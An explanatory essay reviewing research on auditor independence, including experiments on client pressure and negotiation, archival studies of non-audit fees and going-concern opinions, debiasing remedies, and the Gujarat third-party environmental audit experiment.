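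Serving a client well doesn't necessarily harm the audit. Ricci (2017), in *How Higher Performance on Client Service Affects Auditors’ Willingness*, had auditors list things they would do to serve a client, such as being easy to reach. He varied the standard they compared their lists with, so that some thought more highly of their own service than others did. He also asked questions that made them think about either their progress toward satisfying the client or their commitment to that goal. The auditors then valued inventory that was becoming obsolete and that management did not want to write down.

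Among auditors thinking about progress, those who felt they had served the client well gave the inventory a lower value, which meant challenging management more. Among those thinking about commitment, the same feeling led to a higher value. An auditor who thinks she has already done enough for the client may find it easier to refuse the next request. But a firm would have difficulty basing a policy on this, because a few questions could reverse the effect.

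### When the client makes a threat

Koch and Salterio also varied what the client said about the adjustments. In both versions, the client was in merger talks. In the milder version, its managers asked the auditor to consider the adjustments in light of the talks, but did not ask for a waiver or mention future work. In the explicit version, they said any additional changes should be waived and linked the auditor's future engagement to the success of the merger.

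In the published results, auditors who received the explicit demand proposed smaller adjustments than those who received the milder request, but auditors who felt more intense pressure proposed larger adjustments than those who felt less. Koch and Salterio explain this with Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning, suggesting that excessive pressure may leave some auditors unable to justify the client's figure to themselves.

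Other descriptions of the research conflict on the effect of pressure. A January 2015 conference abstract, *Pressures on Audit Partner's Negotiation Strategy and Decision Making*, appears to describe the same experiment and reports that auditors generally resisted explicit pressure but were more likely to give way to subtle pressure. In his interview with Smith Business Insight, Salterio says that implicit pressure reduced scrutiny. Das, Chong and colleagues, in *The effects of performance-based profit-sharing schemes and client pressure*, cite the 2017 paper as showing that higher perceived pressure led to smaller adjustments, the reverse of what the 2017 paper's abstract reports.

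The published version should take precedence over the 2015 draft, but the effect of explicit demands should be treated with caution because its description changed between the two. It possibly changed because a threat gives the auditor a reason to yield but also makes her feel pressured, which gives her a reason to resist. If so, the measured effect of the threat would depend on whether the analysis holds felt pressure constant. The finding on affinity was the same in both versions.

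It is also unclear whether feeling pressured caused the larger adjustments. Experimenters can randomly assign what the client says, but not how much pressure an auditor feels. An auditor who thinks the client must correct $5 million will probably feel more pressured by its refusal than one who thinks $1 million is enough. The researchers found a similar pattern when they re-analysed the American data that Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher published in 2003, but the same doubt applies.

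### Whose profit the client adds to

An auditor's pay may affect how well she resists a threat. In an experiment published in 2025, Das and colleagues recruited 95 auditors, mainly in the US and all at manager level or above. The auditors played a partner whose client had set aside $2 million for obsolete inventory, while the audit team thought it should be $7 million. Each auditor then stated the smallest allowance they would accept.

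Some auditors read that their bonuses depended on the profits of their local office, and others that their bonuses depended on the profits of the whole national firm. The study also varied client pressure, with wording adapted from Koch and Salterio. In the explicit version, the client's finance chief said that a successful merger would probably mean a considerably higher audit fee, and that the client would probably change auditors if the reported profit was reduced. In the implicit version, the auditor had the impression that both might be true, but nobody said so.

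Under explicit pressure, auditors whose bonus depended on the local office were more willing to waive the adjustment than those whose bonus depended on the whole firm. We would expect this from the partner's calculation in the previous section. A client that provides a tenth of a local office's profit might provide a thousandth of the national firm's, so losing it would barely change a firm-wide bonus.

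The bonuses were imaginary, and the participants came from a commercial online panel. The researchers screened them by profession, rank and experience but had no direct contact with them. Both versions also suggested that the firm could lose the client, so the experiment compares a stated threat with an implied one. It cannot show what auditors would have accepted if there had been no threat.

### When the company has already announced its profit

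A client can put pressure on the auditor without asking her for anything, by announcing its yearly earnings before she signs. About 70 percent of US public companies now do this, on average 16 days before the auditor signs. Until 2004, about 75 percent waited at least until the audit report was ready. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the change to new requirements that made audits take longer while companies kept to their usual announcement dates.

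The auditors in the study estimated that an average of 18 percent of audit hours remained when such clients announced their earnings. If the auditor then finds an error, the company has to revise a number that investors have already seen. Its share price may fall, and earlier research links such revisions to auditor dismissals and lower audit fees.

To test whether announcing earnings before the audit is finished affects auditors' judgment, the researchers gave 114 auditors, mostly partners and directors, a case about deferred tax. A company can record an asset for tax it expects to save in future, but the asset is worth little if the company won't earn enough taxable profit to use it. The client had assumed high growth and recorded the asset at full value. A memo from the audit firm's own tax specialists questioned the client's forecasts. Some auditors read that the client had announced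 its earnings 16 days earlier, while others read that the announcement was still a draft and would go out with the audited accounts.

The researchers also varied the strength of the audit committee. The ordinary committee met the legal requirements for independence and expertise. The strong one also asked probing questions and actively helped resolve accounting issues.

| Average rating on an 11-point scale in Bhaskar and colleagues | Earnings still in draft | Earnings announced |
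|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of requiring an adjustment, ordinary committee | 7.69 | 6.46 |
| Likelihood of requiring an adjustment, strong committee | 8.12 | 7.79 |
| Reasonableness of the client's figure, ordinary committee | 4.97 | 5.89 |
| Reasonableness of the client's figure, strong committee | 4.67 | 4.13 |

With an ordinary committee, the announcement made auditors less likely to require a correction. The p-value is 0.028 on the paper's one-tailed test, or about 0.056 on a two-tailed test. The auditors also tended to rate the client's figure as more reasonable, which suggests that some had changed their minds rather than just avoided an argument. The evidence for that difference is even weaker, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.054.

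Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong committee mitigates the effect, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The announcement lowered the likelihood of a correction by 1.23 points with an ordinary committee and by 0.33 points with a strong one. The printed test statistics imply a standard error of roughly 0.95 for the difference between these effects, which is larger than the difference. Their main test compares auditors whose client had an ordinary committee and had announced earnings with all the other auditors. That test could be significant even if a strong committee made auditors stricter whether or not earnings had been announced. The ratings of reasonableness fit their conclusion somewhat better.

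Identifying with the profession may also help. When the researchers split the auditors by their score on Bamber and Iyer's measure of professional identification, the pattern in the likelihood of a correction was significant only among those with lower scores. But the results for ratings of reasonableness were borderline in both groups (p = 0.054 and 0.089), so loyalty to the profession may offer only partial protection.

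About 69 percent of the auditors thought the timing of the announcement would not change their colleagues' assessments. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect is unintentional. But an auditor who had knowingly favored the client might have given the same answer out of loyalty to her colleagues or to hide what she had done.

In older data, Kadous and colleagues found the opposite effect. When the company had already published the disputed accounting in two quarterly reports, auditors felt more pressure but were less likely to accept the accounting. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that early publication was unusual then and felt like an excessive demand, whereas auditors now expect it. In their own experiment, auditors with more clients that announce early were less likely to require a correction, which fits this explanation. But the two experiments used different accounting problems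 and auditors with different levels of experience, so auditors' growing familiarity with early publication may not explain the different results.

### From the misstatement to the amount booked

Negotiation is a normal part of an audit. *Client Characteristics and the Negotiation Tactics of Auditors* (Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez, 2007) cites a survey in which 67 percent of audit partners said they negotiated with more than half of their clients, and all said they negotiated with at least some.

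The obsolete inventory in Das and colleagues' case shows how a finding can shrink. Suppose materiality is $2 million and the following happens after the audit team estimates an allowance of $7 million. The partner, who knows about the merger, decides that one old product might still sell and proposes $6.5 million. The finance chief offers $4 million, and after two meetings they agree on $5.5 million.

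| Stage | Allowance | Reduction in the client's profit | Shortfall from the team's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's draft accounts | $2.0 million | none | $5.0 million |
| Audit team's estimate | $7.0 million | $5.0 million | none |
| Partner's proposal | $6.5 million | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Finance chief's offer | $4.0 million | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Amount agreed | $5.5 million | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |

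The client books the agreed amount by adding $3.5 million to both its cost of sales and its allowance. The remaining $1.5 million is below materiality, so the partner waives it and, if nothing else is wrong, signs a clean opinion. If the waived amount is measured from her proposal, the file will show only $1 million and omit the $500,000 that was dropped before the client saw a number.

A smaller correction can be justified. If the client produced a signed order for some of the old stock, the team should lower its estimate, and the booked amount should fall with it. The merger, by contrast, gives the client a reason to want a higher profit but has no bearing on whether the stock will sell. A useful check on any reduction is therefore to ask what the auditor learned about the inventory between one figure and the next.

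Most of these experiments recorded only what auditors proposed or would accept, so they can't show whether the partner now believes in $5.5 million or has settled for it. *Real effects of reporting key audit matters on auditors' judgment* describes an experiment that separated the two. It concerned key audit matters, the difficult areas that an auditor must describe in the audit report. Auditors proposed smaller adjustments to an estimate when the report would disclose it as a key audit matter, but their judgment of the estimate didn't change, which makes this a fairly pure case of softening. They may have felt that warning readers about the estimate made correcting it less urgent.

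### Which misstatements get through

*Offsetting Misstatements* (Messier and Schmidt, 2018) reports that a survey by Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) found that when an accounting standard was imprecise, auditors were less likely to correct earnings management, in which managers steer the reported profit toward a number they want. This is partly legitimate, because an imprecise standard permits more treatments. But the imprecision also leaves room for the self-serving readings that Hackenbrack and Nelson found.

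Hatfield and colleagues list other circumstances in which research has found that auditors waive corrections more often. These include when the correction is immaterial, which is sensible, and when the audit committee is ineffective, which is more worrying. Auditors also waive more corrections for small clients, which is a little surprising if they mainly fear losing big ones.

Misstatements can also cancel each other out. Suppose the retailer overvalues one investment by $700,000 and undervalues another by $600,000. Its profit is only $100,000 too high, so it may ask the auditor to leave both alone. Under international auditing standards, a material misstatement is unlikely to be one that others can offset, but offsetting may be appropriate within the same account. According to the SEC, Waste Management used this kind of "netting" to hide about $490 million of expenses.

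Messier and Schmidt gave 143 experienced German auditors a case with two offsetting misstatements. If the misstatements were left uncorrected, the client's managers would earn a bonus. The auditors were most likely to require full correction when the misstatements were in different accounts and the client applied no pressure. Under pressure, they were most likely to deny the bonus when the misstatements were in different accounts and the net amount exceeded the materiality limit for a single account, which is the situation where the standards most strongly support refusing.

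Unexpectedly, more experienced auditors were more likely than others to correct both misstatements when there was no pressure, but more likely to waive both when there was. A further experiment confirmed the results. Experience may teach auditors both to spot errors in the accounts and to foresee the consequences of annoying a client. Or experienced auditors may be better at finding a defensible reason to waive a misstatement.

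### Giving way on purpose

An auditor can also make concessions as a tactic. Suppose she finds one large misstatement and several trivial ones. She could drop the trivial ones without mentioning them, since auditors don't have to pursue such small amounts. Or she could show the client the whole list and then openly waive the trivial items, hoping the client will feel obliged to concede something in return.

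Hatfield and colleagues tested this in two experiments with a simulated client. In the first, auditors had eight possible corrections that would all lower the client's profit. They used the tactic most when the client's manager was a tough negotiator and the company was inviting bids for next year's audit. The second experiment kept both conditions and varied only whether the auditor's side had used the tactic. When it had, auditors aimed for a larger correction of the significant item, set a higher minimum and made higher counter-offers. They also felt less resistance from the client, which seems to explain the difference.

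In the inventory example, the partner might waive five trivial items totaling $150,000 and then insist on an allowance of $6.5 million instead of $5.5 million. Reported profit would be $1 million lower than under the original deal, despite the extra concessions. The number of corrections an auditor waives is therefore a poor measure of how far she has given in.

An earlier experiment by Sanchez, Agoglia and Hatfield tested how real client managers respond when an auditor waives small corrections, which a study with a simulated client can't show. The managers became more willing to record significant corrections. They were also more satisfied with the auditor, which could help the auditor keep the contract when it comes up for renewal.

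Clients can use the tactic too. Messier and Schmidt describe a 2010 experiment in which a client's early concession on a small, clear error influenced the outcome on a large, debatable one, apparently by making the auditor feel she should lower her opening position. However, *The effects of client management concessions and ingratiation attempts on auditors' trust* (Messier, Robertson and Simon, 2015) found that concessions did not make auditors more likely to propose adjustments that would let the manager meet analysts' profit forecasts, although flattery slightly increased auditors' trust in a manager who had conceded first. Auditors know that managers care about meeting those forecasts, so they may have been more guarded than they would be about a debatable figure with no obvious target.

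## Do these effects show up in real audits?

Participants in the experiments could not lose a real client or be sued over their judgments. Archival studies examine real audits, where auditors face both risks, but public records seldom show what the auditors thought. Researchers can learn from company filings what a company paid its auditor, which opinion the auditor signed, what profit the company reported and whether it later corrected the figures. They therefore look for patterns that biased judgments would produce, such as fewer warnings for companies that pay their auditors more.

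### What researchers measure

| Measure | Sign of a weak audit | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Going-concern opinion | A company in trouble gets no warning | Nobody knows which companies deserved one |
| Restatement | The company later corrects accounts that the auditor approved | Misstatements that nobody discovers don't count |
| Abnormal accruals | Profit contains large non-cash items that a model can't explain | An unusual business looks the same as a manipulated one |
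| Meeting a target | Profit just reaches analysts' forecasts | Honest good results also reach forecasts |
| Waived adjustment | The auditor found an error and let it stand | Errors she missed or never wrote down are absent |

Researchers like to study going-concern opinions because the auditor alone signs them. But a failure without a warning doesn't prove that the audit was bad, and a company that survives a warning may have survived because the warning prompted its managers to act. A warning can also cause the failure it predicts if it frightens lenders. Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality*, add that many studies define financial trouble so broadly that they include companies with little need of a warning.

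A restatement is stronger evidence, because the company has admitted that the approved accounts were wrong. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) checked the common measures of audit quality against allegations made about auditors, and restatements did best. But two equally careful auditors will have different restatement rates if one has riskier clients. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* warns that this problem affects nearly all studies of restatements, and that controlling for a company's earlier restatements can itself bias the results.

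Abnormal accruals are the most common measure in this research and probably the noisiest. Accruals are the part of profit that the company has not yet received or paid in cash. If the retailer reports a profit of $10 million but its operations brought in $7 million in cash, its accruals are $3 million. The researcher then predicts what they should be, usually from the company's sales growth and its property and equipment:

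abnormal accruals = actual accruals − predicted accruals

If the prediction is $1 million, the other $2 million is abnormal. It could come from an inflated estimate or from heavy credit sales in December.

Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found that abnormal accruals, ignoring their direction, averaged 8.7 percent of assets in a sample of 4,952 American companies. If the retailer had assets of $100 million, that would be $8.7 million, nearly its entire profit and 17 times the amount that counts as material. Ordinary companies can't all be misstating their profits on that scale, so most of these abnormal accruals must come from normal business or errors in the model.

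### The dispute over non-audit fees

Non-audit services tend to earn higher margins than auditing, so an auditor who sells them has more to lose by annoying the client. Selling them might also improve the audit, because the firm's auditors can use what its consultants learn about the client's business. Fee data show only the net result of these two effects.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that American companies which paid their auditors a larger share of fees for non-audit services had larger abnormal accruals and met analysts' forecasts more often. Habib's *Non-Audit Service Fees and Financial Reporting Quality* (2012) lists p-values of 0.01 for both results, from 2,472 and 2,012 yearly company records. Frankel and colleagues found no significant link with small increases in profit, another possible sign of managed earnings. Habib writes that the drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley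 Act relied on this work when they banned auditors from selling nine kinds of service to their audit clients.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the tests on 3,069 yearly records, adjusting the accruals for each company's performance. They also found larger abnormal accruals where the non-audit share was higher (p = 0.02). But the link disappeared when they looked only at accruals that raised profit, which are the ones a client would usually press for. They found no significant link between the non-audit share and meeting forecasts either. Habib's table lists that link as significant, but with a p-value of 0.24.

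DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied going-concern opinions at 1,158 distressed American companies. They found no significant link between these opinions and the share of fees that came from non-audit services (p = 0.49).

These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Habib converts each one into a correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The accruals result is 0.05 for Frankel and colleagues and 0.04 for Ashbaugh and colleagues, and the going-concern result for DeFond and colleagues is 0.02. All three point toward weaker audits. A study of *n* companies has an 80 percent chance of finding a significant result only if the true correlation is at least about 2.8/√*n*. For the 1,158 companies DeFond and colleagues studied, that is 0.08, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Frankel and colleagues reported. The conversion is rough,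 because the original studies also adjusted for other differences between companies.

The choice of fee measure matters more. A company that pays $10,000 for its audit and $10,000 for advice has the same 50 percent fee ratio as one that pays $10 million for each, but only the second is worth much to a large audit firm. Ashbaugh and colleagues therefore preferred total fees, and with that measure neither their accruals result nor that of Frankel and colleagues is significant. In British data from Antle and colleagues (2006), abnormal accruals were larger when non-audit services made up a higher share of fees, but smaller when the amount paid for those services was higher.

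The ratio also falls when the auditor does more work. Suppose the retailer pays $100,000 for its audit and $100,000 for tax advice. If doubts about its survival double the audit work and the audit fee, the ratio drops from 50 to 33 percent. The auditor may then issue a warning, and the data will include a warning at a company with a low ratio, even though the tax advice didn't influence the auditor.

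### Adding up the studies

Habib pooled 38 studies that used the fee ratio, with 92,511 observations in total. Higher ratios were associated with poorer reporting, with an average correlation of 0.021. The correlation is highly statistically significant because there are so many observations, but it explains only about 0.04 percent of the variation in reporting quality.

Some of the pooled results reflect investors' reactions rather than auditors' behaviour. Two studies of how share prices responded to companies' earnings, which show how far investors trusted the audit, carry 41 percent of the weight. Habib's group of audit-opinion studies also includes two studies of shareholders' votes on the auditor. The group's average is 0.017, which is significant, but recalculating it from Habib's printed figures without the votes gives 0.009, which is not (z ≈ 1.1). The twelve studies of earnings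 management average 0.029 and remain significant, though they mostly use abnormal accruals. Across all measures, the twenty results based on total fees average 0.005, which is not significant.

Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published from 1985 to 2022. They conclude that most found no significant effect of non-audit services on audits themselves, although investors tend to distrust auditors who earn a lot from those services. Of the nineteen studies of going-concern warnings they list, four found fewer warnings where non-audit fees were higher and ten found no significant link. In the other five, the result depended on factors such as the kind of service, the auditor or the period.

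Counting studies this way makes "no effect" look better supported than it is. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* (Read, 2015) found no significant link at 203 American companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013. By the same formula, a sample of that size would usually miss any correlation below about 0.2.

Journals may also have distorted the published evidence, though it is hard to say in which direction. Quick and colleagues point out that journals normally prefer significant results. But Jere Francis, an accounting professor whom Habib quotes, suspected the opposite in this case. He wrote in 2004 that the Frankel study had upset the accounting establishment, and that leading journals then published failures to confirm it, which they would not usually do.

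### Fewer warnings, but better ones?

Auditors who earn more from a client might give fewer warnings because they are protecting the income or because they know the client better. In *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization*, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange tried to distinguish these explanations by checking what happened to the companies afterwards. They studied 1,791 Australian companies from 2004 to 2013 that were in financial distress or had received a going-concern opinion. Higher non-audit fees were associated with fewer warnings, whether measured as an amount or as a ratio to audit fees (p < 0.01 for both). They were also associated with more accurate opinions, meaning a warning before a failure or no warning before survival.

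The accuracy result needs careful interpretation. Only 97 of the 1,791 companies failed, so almost anything that reduces warnings will look like an improvement in judgment on this measure. Auditors had warned 58 of the companies that failed and had not warned 660 of the 1,694 that survived, which made them "correct" in 718 cases, or 40 percent. An auditor who never warned any company would have been correct in 95 percent.

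Geiger and colleagues recognise the problem and analyse the two kinds of error separately. They report that auditors make fewer of both as non-audit fees rise. Either leniency or greater knowledge could explain fewer needless warnings to companies that survived. Fewer missed failures would be evidence of knowledge rather than leniency, but that finding is based on only 97 failed companies.

A third explanation is that a company with decent prospects may be more willing to pay for advice, and an auditor who sees the same prospects will be less inclined to warn. The advisory work would then neither bias the auditor nor improve her knowledge of the company. By one of the study's two measures, the failed companies had indeed bought less from their auditors.

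### Large clients in small offices

A firm with thousands of clients could lose almost any one of them without much harm, but the loss may be serious for a partner in one of its smaller offices. Reynolds and Francis examined 6,747 American companies that the largest firms audited in 1996, and used the letterhead of each audit report to identify which of 499 local offices had signed it. By their measure, the largest client of each firm accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the firm's business, while the average client accounted for about 8 percent of its local office's business.

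Among 2,439 companies with a loss or negative cash flow, the clients that mattered most to an office received slightly more warnings (p = 0.06), although they should have received fewer if dependence made auditors lenient. According to the printed estimate, a client's odds of a warning rise by about 13 percent when its share of the office rises by ten percentage points. Clients that mattered more to an office also had smaller abnormal accruals.

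Reynolds and Francis conclude that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighs fear of losing the client. They note that a claim for a 10 percent fall in the value of General Motors would have exceeded the yearly global revenue of any of these firms. In the earlier formula for whether a firm gains by waiving a correction, a large client raises both *V* (what the client is worth to the firm) and *L* (what a scandal would cost), so economic theory doesn't predict which way client size should push an auditor.

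Their measure of importance is doubtful, though. Lacking figures for fees, they divided the logarithm of each client's sales by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's listed clients. Logarithms greatly shrink differences in size. If an office has one client that sells $1 billion a year and nine that sell $10 million each, the large client has 92 percent of the sales but only 14 percent by this measure. A client scores highly mainly because its office has few others, so the study may have found that small offices are a little stricter. The results did hold when the researchers left out offices with fewer than three clients.

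Reynolds and Francis also assume that auditors treat their less important clients objectively. If auditors are equally lenient with everyone who pays them, this comparison will show no difference.

Francis sent the manuscript to the SEC in September 2000, when the agency was proposing to ban consulting for audit clients. He argued in his letter that there was no evidence that dependence on large clients' fees made auditors lenient. He held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the firms in the study. This seems relevant in research on whether money influences judgment, though it is no reason to reject the numbers.

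### Years together

Selling advice also brings an auditor closer to the client's managers, and Quick and colleagues list this familiarity as a threat separate from fees. In the laboratory, auditors who felt more affinity for a client proposed smaller adjustments.

Archival studies usually measure closeness by the number of years an auditor has had the client. Most studies find that longer relationships produce better audits, according to Bell and colleagues (2015) in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*. This is the opposite of what we would expect if auditors became more lenient as they got to know the managers. Non-audit fees also seem to do more harm early in the relationship. Quick and colleagues cite an American study by Gul and colleagues (2007) and an Australian one by Singh and colleagues (2019), in which higher non-audit fees were associated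 with larger profit-raising accruals when the relationship was short.

This is more consistent with financial pressure than with friendship. A new auditor knows the business less well, and if her firm bid low to win the work, it has to keep the client to earn the money back. But relationships may last longer when the client has little to hide, which would make long-serving auditors look good. Length of tenure is also a poor measure of closeness, since a partner may have known the finance director since university or may still dislike him after ten audits.

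### Why the results conflict

Nobody assigns clients, fees or auditors at random. A company that wants a lenient auditor can look for one, and a company that buys a lot of advice may differ from one that doesn't in ways that affect its accounts. In a study described by Quick and colleagues, De Simone and colleagues (2015) found that American companies that bought tax services from their auditors were less likely to disclose serious weaknesses in their financial controls. The researchers traced this to companies fixing the weaknesses in time, though auditors keeping quiet could have produced the same pattern.

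Researchers can separate the auditor's knowledge from her incentives by looking at future fees. She can't learn anything this year from advice she will sell next year, but the hope of selling it might influence her. A study by Causholli and colleagues (2014), also in the review, found that before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, clients that went on to buy more non-audit services had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to move ordinary costs into "special items". Neither pattern appeared after the Act.

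This is probably the best archival evidence that the prospect of income affects audits, but it is not very strong. The researchers found no link between future fees and going-concern opinions or restatements. Growth could also explain the result, since a fast-growing company might have unusual accruals this year and need advice next year anyway.

An auditor who sells other services may also pay less attention to the audit. Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* describes Beardsley and colleagues' study of 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013. As audit fees fell, the offices focused more on selling other services, and their clients restated their financial statements more often. A partner who is busy pitching consulting work has less time for the audit, even if she has no wish to please the client.

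Measurement error can also hide an effect. If half of the variation in a fee measure is random noise, the estimate from a simple regression will be only about half of the true effect. Biswas, Griffin and Lont (2025), in *Long term trends in non-audit fees and audit quality*, reduced this problem by grouping companies so that some of the random errors cancel out. They found that higher non-audit fees reduced the percentage of going-concern opinions around the time the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, and that restatements were also higher then. They interpret the later trends as consistent with better audits.

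The law therefore seems to matter, but the Act changed the rules for auditors, audit committees and executives at about the same time. It is hard to tell from the data which change helped, or whether auditors were just more careful after watching Arthur Andersen collapse.

Comparing countries doesn't settle it either. If the threat of lawsuits keeps American auditors honest, non-audit fees should do more harm where lawsuits are rarer. Most of the British studies that Quick and colleagues reviewed do find weaker audits where non-audit fees are higher, but a study of private companies in Norway found no link with going-concern opinions. Ratzinger-Sakel (2013), in *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence*, found no overall link among distressed German manufacturers from 2005 to 2009, although auditors there face less risk of being sued. The German test was weak, though, as Quick and colleagues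 argue, because it used a paragraph in which the auditor draws attention to doubts the company has already disclosed, so the client had little reason to resist.

### What the records can show about judgment

None of the fee studies can detect anchoring. Auditors see the client's figures whether fees are high or low, so anchoring would weaken both groups of audits and cancel out of the comparison. A link between fees and missing warnings could come from motivated reasoning or from softening, since either would produce the same signed opinion. A restatement is even weaker evidence of the cause, because it can also follow from careless testing or a well-hidden fraud.

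Records of adjustments come closer to showing softening. If an auditor writes in the file that an allowance should be $7 million and later accepts $5.5 million without new evidence, a researcher can see the change. But the file would show no change if, before recording anything, she had anchored on the client's figure, persuaded herself that $5.5 million was right, or softened her estimate. So these records can reveal some softening, but the absence of waived adjustments is not evidence that an audit was unbiased.

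Besides the inspection documents on materiality described earlier, researchers have obtained audit firms' reviews of their own completed audits. Bell and colleagues used such reviews and found no overall link between non-audit fees and the quality that a firm's reviewers assigned to its audits. Higher non-audit fees went with better assessments for companies registered with the SEC and worse ones for private companies. This would make sense if regulators and lawsuits restrain auditors of public companies, though private companies differ in many other ways. The reviewers also worked for the firm that earned the fees, which may have biased their assessments.

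The archival effects are much smaller than the laboratory's. In the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, the difference between auditors working for the company and those working for an investor corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.18, about nine times Habib's average. Part of the gap must come from noisy measures. The comparisons also differ, because the experiment changed whom the auditor worked for, while the archival studies compare auditors who all worked for the client but earned different amounts.

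The weak results on fees therefore don't rule out that working for a client biases auditors, whatever the fee. They also fit the same researchers' finding that agents' private valuations favored their own side under every pay scheme, though that experiment was too small to rule out an effect of pay. The archival research does count against the simpler view that auditors reliably become more lenient as a client pays them more. It provides modest evidence, mostly from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, that incentives matter, but it does not address anchoring or whether biased auditors know they are biased.

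Almost every company in these records paid its own auditor, so the records contain no comparison group of auditors that someone else chose and paid. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat created such a group.

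## What reduces the biases, and what makes them worse?

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid the auditor. Most proposed remedies let the client keep doing both and change something smaller, such as the order in which the auditor reads the file, the wording of her instructions or what her supervisor rewards. These remedies are cheaper, but they suit different problems from the Gujarat reform. A checklist won't stop an auditor who is knowingly falsifying a report, but correcting one who has anchored on the client's figure doesn't require changing who pays her.

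### Changing how the auditor works

The most direct remedy for anchoring is for the auditor to write down her own expectation before she sees the client's figure. In Pike and colleagues' experiment, doing this raised the share of audit seniors who found the true cause of the error from 13 to 54 percent. The remedy is harder to apply to an estimate that exists only inside the client's model. Teaching auditors about anchoring may also help a little, since Henrizi and colleagues found that auditors who knew about such biases were less prone to them.

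Once the auditor has seen the figure, a remedy has to change how she looks for evidence and weighs it. Austin, Hammersley and Ricci (2019), in *Improving Auditors’ Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management’s Estimate Assumptions*, think auditors start with a preference for supporting management's accounting, which biases their preliminary conclusion. They then interpret the evidence in light of that conclusion and dismiss what doesn't fit. The study tested giving auditors a "balanced focus". For the garden centres, this would mean looking for reasons why 3 percent growth might be too high as well as for documents that support it. A specific request like this seems more promising than a general one. Listing the flaws of a weak test made audit seniors trust it less, whereas telling auditors to be sceptical did not improve their use of prefilled workpapers.

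A firm can also change the wording of its guidance. Nolder, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis (2022), in *Nudging auditors' unconscious to improve performance on an accounting estimate task*, gave 58 experienced auditors a case about an estimate at a fictional German electronics manufacturer. Half then received guidance containing words such as "receptive", "alert" and "unbiased", and the other half received guidance with the auditing standard's usual verbs, such as "test" and "review". The auditors with the sceptical wording gave more valid arguments both for and against management's estimate, judged better whether it was reasonable, and agreed with each other more. But they did not recommend significantly more testing.

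This is a little puzzling, because Nolder and colleagues also found that the auditors who felt most concerned recommended the most testing, and that concern stayed high with the sceptical wording but fell with the ordinary wording. If concern leads to testing, the sceptical group should have recommended more of it. Perhaps concern doesn't cause the testing, or perhaps the experiment was too small to detect the difference. With 29 auditors in each group, it would miss an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation more often than not, and the effect of changing a few words could easily be that small.

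A separate 2015 experiment by Griffith and three colleagues tried to put auditors into a more deliberative mindset before they assessed an estimate. Bauer, Bucaro and Estep (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting*, count it among several studies in which a prompt changed what auditors did. Their own prompt had mixed results, so it is risky to assume that an auditor who thinks harder about her duties will be stricter.

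### Whom the auditor answers to

Whether having to justify a judgment improves it depends a great deal on whether people know what the other person wants to hear. Suppose a partner has said that she thinks the retailer's 2 percent allowance is fine. Her subordinate can most easily avoid criticism by agreeing and collecting reasons for 2 percent. If she hasn't revealed her view, he has a reason to examine both sides before he commits himself, because she might ask why he accepted 2 percent when last year's defaults were higher, or why he wants a correction when collections improved in December.

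In Wilks's experiment, auditors distorted evidence toward a superior's known view, which fits the first half of this argument. A partner could apply the second half at no cost by withholding her opinion until the subordinate has written up his. It also matters when people learn that they must explain their answers, because those who learn only after answering will probably just defend what they said.

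However, supervisors in an audit firm find it hard to hide their preferences from subordinates, who know that the audit has a budget and that everyone would like to finish. Subordinates also learn from how supervisors treat their colleagues. Brazel and colleagues (2016) found that supervisors penalise auditors whose scepticism turns up no misstatement, even when the scepticism was appropriate.

Judging auditors by results could strongly discourage them from investigating. Suppose an auditor sees ten estimates, each with a 10 percent chance of containing a $2 million error, and can investigate each one for $3,000 of staff time. Investigating all ten would cost $30,000 and find one error on average, so she should do it. But a supervisor who judges her by results would see nine investigations that went over budget and found nothing, and she would soon learn to stop investigating. The supervisor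 should instead ask whether each investigation made sense given what the auditor knew when she started it, though this is difficult once the supervisor knows that there was no error.

An auditor's report could also be checked against a second measurement. If someone may re-measure what she reports, and she can't see the result in advance, her best way to match it is to measure carefully.

### Auditors the factory did not choose

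Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. As in most financial audits, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would have cost about $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. This happened even though the regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

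Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly put 233 of the 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings unannounced, typically about ten days later, and auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how close their readings came to the colleges'. The more accurate half received $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter received $700.

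Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93 percent of these factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. The auditors had put 73 percent of the readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

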